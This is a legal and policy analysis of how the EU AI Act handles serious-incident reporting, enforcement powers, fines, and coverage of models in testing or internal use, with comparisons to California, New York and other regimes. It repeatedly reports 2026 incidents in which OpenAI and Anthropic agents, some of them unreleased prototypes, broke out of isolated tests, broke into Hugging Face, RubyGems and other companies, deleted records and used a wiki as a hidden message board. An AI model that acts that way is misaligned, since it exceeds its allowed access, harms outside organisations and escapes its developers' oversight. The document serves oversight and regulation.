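A model can do serious harm even after its provider has tested it, added safeguards and protected its weights. Article 55(1)(c) therefore requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to investigate providers, order changes to their models and fine them.

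### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

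This definition mainly serves the rules on high-risk systems and fits Article 55 badly. It refers to systems rather than models, though this may matter little in practice because an agent would probably count as a system. The bigger problem is that the list does not mention cyber attacks. If an agent broke into a company and copied its source code, nobody would die and no power grid would fail, so the Commission would have to argue that the theft seriously harmed property, or that it exposed personal data and so breached fundamental rights.

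The Code adds a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights. It also lowers the threshold for reporting. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a signatory must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure if it reasonably suspects that its model was the cause, even without proof.

The Act does not require companies to report near misses. In late May 2026, about six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, a team at OpenAI noticed unauthorised activity by some of the company's agents. Unless the agents had already done serious harm, the Act did not require OpenAI to report this. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses the term "serious AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident, but the Act has no equivalent. A duty to report such hazards would produce many reports about events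 that caused no harm, but it would also have given officials a reason to question OpenAI in May rather than after the break-in.

### Deadlines and contents of a report

The Code's deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
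| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The period begins when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, not when the harm occurs. A provider that investigates slowly can therefore report long after the harm and still meet the deadline. Article 73 sets the same deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days for providers of high-risk systems, so the Code added the five-day category. EU data-protection law allows 72 hours to report a leak of personal data, and an agent that steals customer records could trigger both reporting duties.

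According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Commitment 9 of the Code also requires an incident report to cover what happened and when, who was harmed, how the model was involved, the root cause and what the provider is doing about it. The provider must send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must also look for incidents in the media, research papers and databases, give users and other outsiders a way to report them, and keep its records for at least five years.

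A provider needs to collect evidence before it knows that anything serious has happened. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that early signs of an incident are often scattered and easily lost or overwritten before the provider learns of the incident. OpenAI lost its agents' messages in this way when staff rebuilt the overloaded server in early July.

The Code's deadlines apply only to its signatories. Meta, which has not signed, must report "without undue delay" but has no fixed number of days. A signatory that misses a deadline does not automatically break the Act, but it would find it hard to argue that it reported without undue delay, because it had accepted that deadline.

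### Was OpenAI's wiki report late?

On 5 September 2026 OpenAI publicly confirmed that its agents had used DseWiki as a message board. Two days later the Commission told Reuters that OpenAI had filed an incident report on the case. According to Cornelißen, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived, but said such reports "are not just a tick-box". The arrival date matters because OpenAI's managers had reportedly known about the case for weeks.

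Suppose OpenAI learned of the incident on 22 August and filed the report on 5 September. If the incident was a serious cybersecurity breach, the report was due on 27 August and was nine days late. If it was serious harm to property, the report was due on 6 September and was on time. If it was neither, OpenAI did not have to report it.

It may well have been neither, since Reuters judged the agents' behaviour closer to spam than to hacking. OpenAI could have filed the report as a precaution. Its agents' attack on RubyGems in May, which researchers disclosed on 11 September, looks more like a cybersecurity breach. Outsiders cannot tell whether the wiki report was late without knowing when it arrived and when OpenAI recognised the agents as its own. The Commission knows when the report arrived and can require OpenAI to disclose when it recognised the agents.

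Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, quotes a Commission official who said that both companies had informed the Commission before they went public in July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about Hugging Face on 19 July, and the company announced its role on 21 July. If OpenAI became aware of the incident on the day of the alarm, it met the five-day deadline. Anthropic had found its three break-ins by 24 July and made them public on 30 July, so it met the deadline only if it told the Commission by 29 July.

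Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. His complaint is consistent with the official's account, because providers report to the AI Office and Article 55 does not require them to tell Parliament or the public.

### Information requests and model evaluations

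The Commission enforces the duties on models itself, through the AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) contrasts this with EU data-protection law, which national authorities enforce inconsistently and sometimes with too few staff.

The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. If these do not settle its concerns, it can use its formal powers. Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents a provider must keep under the Act and any other information it needs to check compliance. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request.

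Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, either to check compliance when it has insufficient information or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the practical rules. The Commission first adopts a decision that states what access it needs and by when. It can request the weights, the source code, the servers and every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

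The Commission can also require the provider to stop logging officials' use of the model, so that the provider cannot see their questions and train the next version to answer them. Officials may inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs, which could help them detect whether it is deliberately underperforming. This is much more access than ENISA is known to have had when Anthropic voluntarily let it test Mythos 5.

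### Orders to change or withdraw a model

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties. It can also require the provider to reduce a risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also removes or disables copies that customers already have.

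The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that would deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and end the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often settle by promising to change their behaviour. Commitments could suit a case about faulty test environments, because the provider can fix those faster than the Commission can prove an infringement. But the Commission would have to make the commitments specific enough to check, or the provider could satisfy it with vague assurances.

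The implementing regulation lets the Commission act faster if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission can then order interim measures, including keeping the model off the market, on a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act. The regulation's legal basis is the Act's provisions on procedures for evaluations and fines, so a provider might argue in court that it cannot create a power to stop sales.

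Even the strongest order would have had limited effect in the Hugging Face case, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased prototype and the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards in customers' versions.

### How large a fine can be

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher:

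| Annual turnover | 3 per cent of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |

The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Below that, the fixed amount sets the limit and can be a much larger share of turnover: 7.5 per cent for the company with a turnover of €200 million. A fast-growing company benefits because the percentage applies to the previous year's turnover. If its turnover rises from €5 billion in one year to €20 billion in the next, a fine in the second year could not exceed €150 million, but a fine in the third could reach €600 million.

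The Commission can impose a fine if a provider intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

- breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models
- fails to answer an information request, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- does not carry out a measure ordered under Article 93
- refuses access for an evaluation.

The maximum fine is the same for all four. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but Article 101 does not. Foo's figures of up to 7 per cent cover the whole Act, including its higher fines for banned practices.

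The provider's intention or negligence matters here. In the Hugging Face case, the Commission could therefore ask whether a careful company would have acted on the signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May and early July, without deciding whether the agents "meant" to break in.

The maximum of 3 per cent is lower than the 4 per cent under EU data-protection law and the 6 per cent under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A fine of 3 per cent equals about 11 days of a company's sales. Exclusion from the EU could cost a large provider more than such a fine. A company with a turnover of €20 billion that made a fifth of its sales in the EU would lose €4 billion a year in sales.

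### From opening a case to a fine

To impose a fine, the Commission opens proceedings and sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. It can see the documents mentioned in the findings, and its outside lawyers and experts can see most of the rest of the file under confidentiality rules. When setting the fine, the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted and any commitments the provider made under the Code. The provider can appeal to the Court of Justice of the EU, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

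The regulation sets no deadline for the Commission to finish a case. The Commission has five years from the infringement to impose a fine, and an information request or the opening of proceedings restarts that period. The overall limit is ten years, not counting time spent in court. Developers will release many new models in that time, so a fine is a poor way to stop a dangerous model. Interim measures and binding commitments are better suited.

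The timing of the 2026 break-ins may also make fines harder to impose. They all happened before Article 101 took effect on 2 August, although Article 55 already applied. A provider could argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct from before that date. The Commission would have a stronger case over a failure that continued into August, such as an uncorrected flaw in a risk assessment. It could also fine a company for misleading answers to its requests, because the company would have given them after Article 101 took effect.

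### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. The date comes from Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU and could follow the process first-hand. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found them less simple than the title suggests. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that they had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission confirmed the number on 1 September but did not name the companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

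Accounts differ on who received which questions. Regnier said on 1 September that the questionnaires mostly concerned safety and copyright, and later described two strands, one on safety and security and one on copyright and transparency. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), relaying a Euractiv report, describes security requests to selected leading developers and separate copyright requests to more than 30 companies. Mätzler describes requests to providers of general-purpose models, with additional questions on Article 55 for those with systemic-risk models. These accounts are compatible if most companies received only the general questions and a smaller group also received those on security.

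The security questions covered protection of the models against theft by people or other AI systems, and the security of the buildings and machines that house them. They also covered outside evaluators' access, what companies did with the evaluators' recommendations, and how companies monitored use after release.

OpenAI and Anthropic probably did not receive the August security requests, although the Commission has not confirmed this. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests had not gone to every provider because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some. According to Cornelißen, they went mainly to companies without such contacts, and the Commission was in close contact with both OpenAI and Anthropic. A provider that cooperates informally can apparently avoid a formal request for a while.

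The Commission's tone changed on 11 September, when Regnier said it was "high time" for the providers "to get their house in order" and warned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. This was the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents. It announced no order, and nothing since suggests that it is preparing a recall.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, adds that the companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. "Investigating" here means requesting information under Article 91, not opening proceedings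 that can end in a fine.

Uuk's newsletter, by contrast, reports that the Commission questioned the two companies in November. These may have been follow-up questions, or the newsletter may have been describing the October requests. A single set of requests is slightly more likely, because both accounts mention questions about effects on the EU.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources expected a case to be based on poor risk assessment during internal research, but lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such research. Stanciuc (2026) summarises the report in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* and quotes a Commission spokesperson, who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the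 replies. By 6 December the Commission had not announced formal proceedings or a fine.

Christoph's comparison with the Digital Services Act suggests that the Commission could get AI developers to take the AI Act more seriously even without fining them. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X within months of the Digital Services Act's main duties taking effect, and later against several other platforms. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but the platforms began to take the law more seriously once the Commission asked questions and published its preliminary findings. So far, the Commission has not published its questions to AI developers or their answers.

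### Can the AI Office do the work?

The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to The Next Web. If Article 55 covers the 5 to 15 companies that the Code's drafters expected, that is about two to seven people per company. These staff also have to read model reports, prepare guidance and deal with incidents.

Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports slightly higher figures from Virkkunen's answer to a question from a member of Parliament. Virkkunen said the AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of those 40 had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The two counts may differ in which posts they include.

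On 31 July the Commission announced that 38 more people would begin monitoring AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). If all of them joined the 36 evaluators, the unit would have 74 people. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In May, five members of Parliament from different political groups had warned that the AI Office's resources did not match "the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks".

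The amount of evidence is also a problem. The AI Office could read only a tiny fraction of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched, so it would have to check the search by taking samples, using its own model or studying Anthropic's method.

The scientific panel provides expertise that the AI Office would struggle to hire. According to the European Commission, its 60 members serve two-year terms and mostly work at universities. They include Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs who drafted the Code, and Hjalmar Wijk, who investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that improves itself. The panel can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, but its members have other jobs and cannot replace full-time investigators.

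The Commission can also hire outside testers. It can appoint panel members directly, choose from a list compiled after an open call, or use the EU's normal procurement procedures. Before appointing a tester, it has to consider the tester's contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This protects independence but makes recruitment harder, because the testers with the most experience of advanced models often gained it by working for the developers. Irregular, for example, has worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify a tester, so the Commission will have to weigh independence against skill.

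The Commission had to negotiate for access to Mythos, but since August it no longer has to negotiate for access to models. It has not announced an evaluation under Article 92, so nobody knows how well its new power works against a company that resists.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The 2026 amending regulation did not change the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Wilson Sonsini notes that it also did not change the date on which those powers took effect. The consolidated text of Article 101 shows no amendment.

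The AI Office now supervises more AI systems. It is the sole supervisor of systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and of systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. It therefore supervises both ChatGPT and the OpenAI models behind it, while a national authority generally supervises a start-up's chatbot that runs on a Mistral model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that the AI Office has begun to enforce the transparency rules and the bans on certain practices for these systems.

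This arrangement helps security because one authority can examine the model, the product's filters and the tools an agent can use, any of which may contain a flaw. But Christoph warned before the regulation passed that the additional duties would worsen the AI Office's staff shortage. If complaints about chatbots and deepfakes take up too much time, the most dangerous models may get less attention than before.

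### Finding incidents that companies do not report

The AI Office still learns about most incidents from the companies or from outsiders who happen to notice them, as Hugging Face and the Wikimedia Foundation did. At least two victims of Anthropic's models did not notice the attacks, and the Office would not have seen them as they happened, however many inspectors it had in Brussels.

More staff could help the AI Office check what companies report, but the office also needs other sources of information. In August it opened a channel for companies that build products on general-purpose models to report infringements by the models' providers. It also launched a confidential tool for whistleblowers who work with AI providers. The whistleblower tool may be more useful for incidents inside a laboratory, because customers cannot see what happens there. Someone on the OpenAI team that noticed the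 agents' activity in May could now report it to the AI Office, even if the company did not consider it a serious incident.

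## Whether the Act covers models in testing or internal use

Developers were still testing most of the AI models that broke into outside organisations in 2026, and OpenAI never intended to release the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had guessed credentials and entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. If the duties in Article 55 begin only when a provider places a model on the market, they do not apply while a developer tests an unreleased model.

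Internal use means that a company's own staff use a model for real work, such as writing code or designing the next model. A company may do this for months before releasing the model, or may never release it. The legal arguments about internal use differ from those about testing.

### The case against coverage

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. Article 3(63) also leaves models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" out of its definition of a general-purpose model. A company counts as a model's provider only if it places the model on the market.

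Zhang Ying, writing in September for the Chinese publication Internet Law Review, argues that these definitions together leave a structural gap. Until release, a research model is not legally a general-purpose model and its developer is not its provider, however dangerous the model is. Zhang says the gap arose because lawmakers had a finished, unchanging model in mind.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks the Act's drafters never imagined agents escaping during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports his comments.

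This reading gives companies a clear starting date and fits recital 25's aim of not undermining research and development. Recital 97 also supports it, since it states that the duties on models apply once a model is on the market.

### The case for coverage

Article 55(1)(b), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its release or use. Spain's compromise draft left out development, so the negotiators probably added it deliberately.

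Under recital 114, providers should evaluate a model before its first release and take measures "along the entire model's lifecycle". Recital 115 calls for a report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The duty to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model can arise before the main training run begins, which suggests that the Act applies before release.

The Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) had already reported, before the incidents, that the Commission dates a model's lifecycle from that training run.

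Opponents can answer that "development" in Article 55 has a narrower meaning. On this view, a provider that releases a model must deal with risks that arose earlier, such as poisoned training data, but had no duty while developing the model. They can add that recitals only help to interpret the law. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, cites a series of Court of Justice judgments for the rule that a recital cannot override an article.

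The Commission's reading is still the better one for a model that the company later sells in the EU. The Act requires some steps before release, and a provider cannot carry them out properly if it ignores development risks until then. This argument is much weaker for a model that the company never sells.

The Act could also apply through the last sentence of Article 2(8), which excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. A model that reaches the internet does not necessarily meet this definition. OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test, and Anthropic believed that its cyber tests had no internet connection, so neither company was running such a trial. A company that deliberately gives an unreleased agent access to the live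 web would find it harder to rely on the exemption.

Companies that signed the Code also agreed, under Measure 4.2, to continue developing a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. The Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act, so the Commission could not fine a signatory for conduct that Article 2(8) excludes. But OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, and would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected them to assess risks before release.

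A Commission official who spoke anonymously to Euronews was more cautious than the Commission's public statement, saying, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The two positions are compatible if the duties apply throughout development but the Commission chooses to act only when harm reaches the outside world. The Commission's conduct suggests that it considers models in testing to be covered. Soares writes that it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about its agents' activity on RubyGems in May. According to Constantin, the AI Office also asked companies in its first information requests whether they run their models in environments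 the models cannot break out of.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not settled how far the AI Office's powers reach before a model is released. He said the Act is product law, built on concepts such as "placing on the market".

### Models that only staff use

Pistillo sets out a way in which the Act could cover a model that no customer can buy:

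- Staff rarely use a bare model. They use it inside a system with an interface and tools. The European Commission's AI Act help desk explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system.
- Under Article 3(11), a company puts a system into service when it supplies it to a deployer for first use or "for own use in the Union".
- Under recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market.

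So if an American developer gave an unreleased coding agent to engineers in a European office, the model inside the agent would legally be on the EU market.

The last step rests on a recital, which also contains an exception. The duties on models do not apply if a company uses its own model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines use the same test to describe what is covered. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* reports that the guidelines' examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes that are essential to such a product or service, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

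An agent that books meeting rooms would count as purely internal, but one that writes the code for a chatbot on sale in the EU probably would not. A model that helps train its successor is harder to classify, because it is essential to a product that does not yet exist.

The argument also depends on use "in the Union", so a company could keep it from applying by barring its European staff from using the model. Pistillo points out that Article 2(1)(c) covers systems that a company runs elsewhere if their output is used in the EU, for example when it sends an agent's research results to European colleagues. But that provision concerns systems, so on its own it would not trigger the duties that Article 55 places on model providers.

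Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company builds and uses specifically "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Unlike the exemption in Article 2(8), this exemption still applies after the company starts using the model. A developer might claim it for a model that automates AI research.

Pistillo thinks the exemption is narrow, because recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. The Act does not define either kind of research, so he borrows from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes scaling up production. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model trained to deceive so that researchers can study deception, but not a model that finds ways to use a company's chips more efficiently.

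The comparison has limits because size is a poor test, and Pistillo himself gives the Large Hadron Collider as an example of very large-scale science. Purpose is a better test, although a discovery about how models learn may soon end up in a product. A company that uses the same model for research and ordinary programming cannot claim that research is its sole purpose, so the research exemption probably doesn't cover most advanced general-purpose models.

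### Three models under the two readings

The choice of reading matters most for models that are not on sale when the incident happens:

| Model | If duties begin at release | If duties cover the whole lifecycle | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already on sale in the EU | Covered | Covered | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Unreleased, later sold in the EU | Covered from release | Covered from the main training run | Claude Opus 4.7 |
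| Never sold in the EU | Not covered | Covered only if internal use counts as placing on the market | OpenAI's research prototype |

The Commission's safest case concerns GPT-5.6 Sol. Article 2(8) exempts testing before release, and Sol was already on sale when its agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could object that it was testing a version without the safeguards customers get, but switching off a filter does not create a new model, and the Commission treats a provider's later versions as part of the same model. It would be hard to prove how much harm Sol did, because OpenAI's report attributes the broadest confirmed role to the internal prototype. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes that finding and warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

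Opus 4.7 attacked a real company and deleted records before Anthropic released it. If the duties begin at release, Anthropic had no duty to prevent the attack. But Anthropic discovered it in July, when the model was already on sale, and Article 55(1)(c) has no exception for incidents before release. Anthropic therefore arguably had to report the attack whether the duties begin at release or earlier.

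The lifecycle reading is hard to apply to unreleased models, because a developer may not know during a test whether it will ever sell the model. If coverage depended on whether the company eventually sold the model, it could escape its duties by shelving one that had misbehaved. The Commission would therefore have to consider what the company intended when the incident happened.

The prototype is the hardest model to bring under the Act because OpenAI was testing it, and even Pistillo accepts that testing before internal use is exempt. The Commission would need evidence that OpenAI's European staff also used the prototype for their work, or that OpenAI used it in a process essential to its products. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. An attack by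 unreleased prototypes alone could well not be reportable.

### When the harmed organisation is in the EU

The anonymous official's argument relies on the attack's effects in Europe. Hugging Face operates globally, and the attack affected customers in the EU, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report. But for models, the Act's scope depends on where the provider places them on the market, not on where the victim is. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that its developer had put into service. He is probably right, because a company that loses control of an agent has not supplied it, and both putting into service and placing on the market involve supply.

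A European victim matters more if the Act already covers the model. A systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, and harm to a European organisation is evidence of such an impact. Such harm can also make an incident reportable, for instance if an agent steals Europeans' personal data. If the victim is American, the provider could still have broken Article 55 by failing to assess the risk of an escape, because the same failure could have harmed a European company.

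Other laws may help a European victim even if the AI Act does not. Data-protection law and national laws against hacking do not depend on whether a company has released its model. The EU's Product Liability Directive is less certain to help, because a manufacturer can argue that it did not willingly let the product leave its control. Gori asks whether an AI company's statement that it did not want the harm should be enough, or whether authorities should examine what the company did to prevent it.

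### Incidents before August 2026

The 2026 break-ins came before the Commission gained its power to fine. OpenAI and Anthropic could use this as a defence, and could also argue that they were testing.

A case about a failure that continued into August, in a model already on sale, would avoid both defences, but it would not decide whether the Act covers unreleased models. If a company settled by offering binding commitments, no court would rule on that question either.

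### Why the strongest models may stay internal

The gap would matter less if companies released every model soon after training it. According to a METR report that Pistillo cites, companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones in February and March 2026. At the rate of progress AISI estimated that February, a two-month lead means the internal model can handle cyber tasks about a third longer than the public model can.

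The lead of internal models over public ones could become much larger. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*) that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have found them hard to control in internal tests. It also reported that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If the public models did not improve while internal ones kept improving at AISI's estimated rate, the internal ones could handle tasks almost six times as long after a year.

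If the duties begin at release, a company that withholds a model it considers too dangerous to sell has no legal duty to evaluate it, report its incidents or protect its weights, even though spies would want to steal that model more than any other. Pistillo objects that this reading could leave the Act covering weaker systems in internal use but not the most capable ones.

Distillation widens the gap, because a company could keep a powerful model for itself and sell only a smaller one trained on its answers. If the smaller model stayed below the compute threshold, the security duties might not apply to either model. The Commission could argue that the larger model is essential to a product on sale, but it would first have to know that the model exists.

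Keeping a model internal reduces some risks, because criminals cannot sign up for an account. But it does not prevent theft or escape, and developers often test models without the safeguards in customers' versions. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

An internal model may also help to build its successors, even if it is never released. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and recital 110 mentions models that train other models.

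### Proposals for closing the gap

A Commission spokesperson said in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. If the Commission believes this, it could revise its guidelines to explain when the Act covers models in testing or internal use. Revising them would be quick, but guidelines do not bind companies or courts.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, wants regulators to specify what they can require after an incident, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem. He told Soares that restricting sales is a strong tool but has limits, because a provider can say it has shut down one model and moved to another. His proposal would address the cause of the summer's incidents, but the AI Office could impose it only on models that the Act covers.

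Zhang suggests a new legal category of "quasi-provider" for companies that train and evaluate models they have not released. They would have to monitor a model's written reasoning, isolate test networks in two layers and report security incidents. The category would cover unreleased models more reliably than a broad reading of "placing on the market", but it would probably need new legislation. California's law already refers expressly to internal use.

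Brando Benifei, who negotiated the Act for the European Parliament, believes the Commission has the powers it needs. He would rather have clearer rules "to disincentivize corporate irresponsibility", backed by fines, than a ban on research.

The main objection to wider coverage is that it would drive research out of Europe. This is a serious concern if the duties depend on where staff use a model, because a company could avoid those duties by moving its researchers or denying its European offices access to the model. Pistillo's argument, which relies on "own use in the Union", has this weakness.

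The objection is weaker if the duties depend on sales. The EU could require any company that sells a systemic-risk model in Europe to apply basic security measures to all its comparable models, including unreleased ones. Moving a laboratory from Paris to California would not change the company's duties, and universities and small research groups that sell no such model would be unaffected. Officials would still have trouble inspecting a laboratory outside the EU, and the Act would still not cover a developer that sold nothing in Europe.

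## How other governments regulate the same risks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models that a company uses only internally, which the EU AI Act may not cover. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government and the United Kingdom rely mainly on voluntary testing, and China regulates the services that companies offer to the public.

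| Regime | Who is covered | What companies must assess and publish | Deadline for reporting incidents | Does internal use count? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (Article 55 and the Code) | Models above 10^25 FLOP or designated by the Commission | Systemic risks; full report to the AI Office, public summary only where necessary | 2 to 15 days | Disputed | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
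| California (SB 53) | Models above 10^26 FLOP; main duties only if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | Catastrophic risks; public framework and a public report on each new model | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes | $1 million per violation |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | 72 hours | Yes, if the company develops or operates the model in New York | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
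| South Korea (AI Basic Act) | Systems above 10^26 FLOP | Risks over the system's lifetime; results go to a ministry | No fixed number of days | Unclear | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| China | Generative AI services for the public | Security assessment before launch, mostly of content | 1 to 4 hours for serious network incidents | No | Suspension of the service; fines of up to 10 million yuan in the gravest cases |
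| US federal government | Closed models with advanced cyber skills | Voluntary testing | None | Voluntary testing can begin before release | None, but export controls can cut off access |
| United Kingdom | No model by law | Voluntary testing | None | Only by agreement | None |

### California and New York

SB 53's compute threshold is ten times the EU's. The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would reach it only if its developer trained it on about 42 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that the revenue limit spares smaller companies. A start-up with little revenue and a very capable model would have to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but not explain how it manages the risks.

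The law's main concept is "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyber attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
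- evades the control of its developer or user.

California's lawmakers were worried about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). These match three of the four risks that signatories of the EU's Code must always examine. But the second item in the California law's list leaves out a common form of misuse, because it covers only attacks that a model carries out without human oversight. If criminals closely direct a model through a ransomware attack on a hospital, the attack may not qualify, even if many patients die.

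A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses these risks, when it uses outside assessors and how it protects the weights of unreleased models. It must then follow the framework, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not. This gives the developer a reason to write a vague framework, which is harder to violate. Signatories of the EU's Code also write their own rules, but the AI Office can question whether those rules are good enough.

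The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new model, including a summary of its risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. SB 53 therefore entitles the public to more information than the Code does, though officials receive more under the Code.

California's SB 53 covers internal use much more clearly than the AI Act does. A developer's framework must address the decision to use a model extensively inside the company and the risk that such a model will get around human oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use, by default every three months. OpenAI's unreleased prototype from the Hugging Face attack could therefore fall under SB 53 if its training passed the compute threshold.

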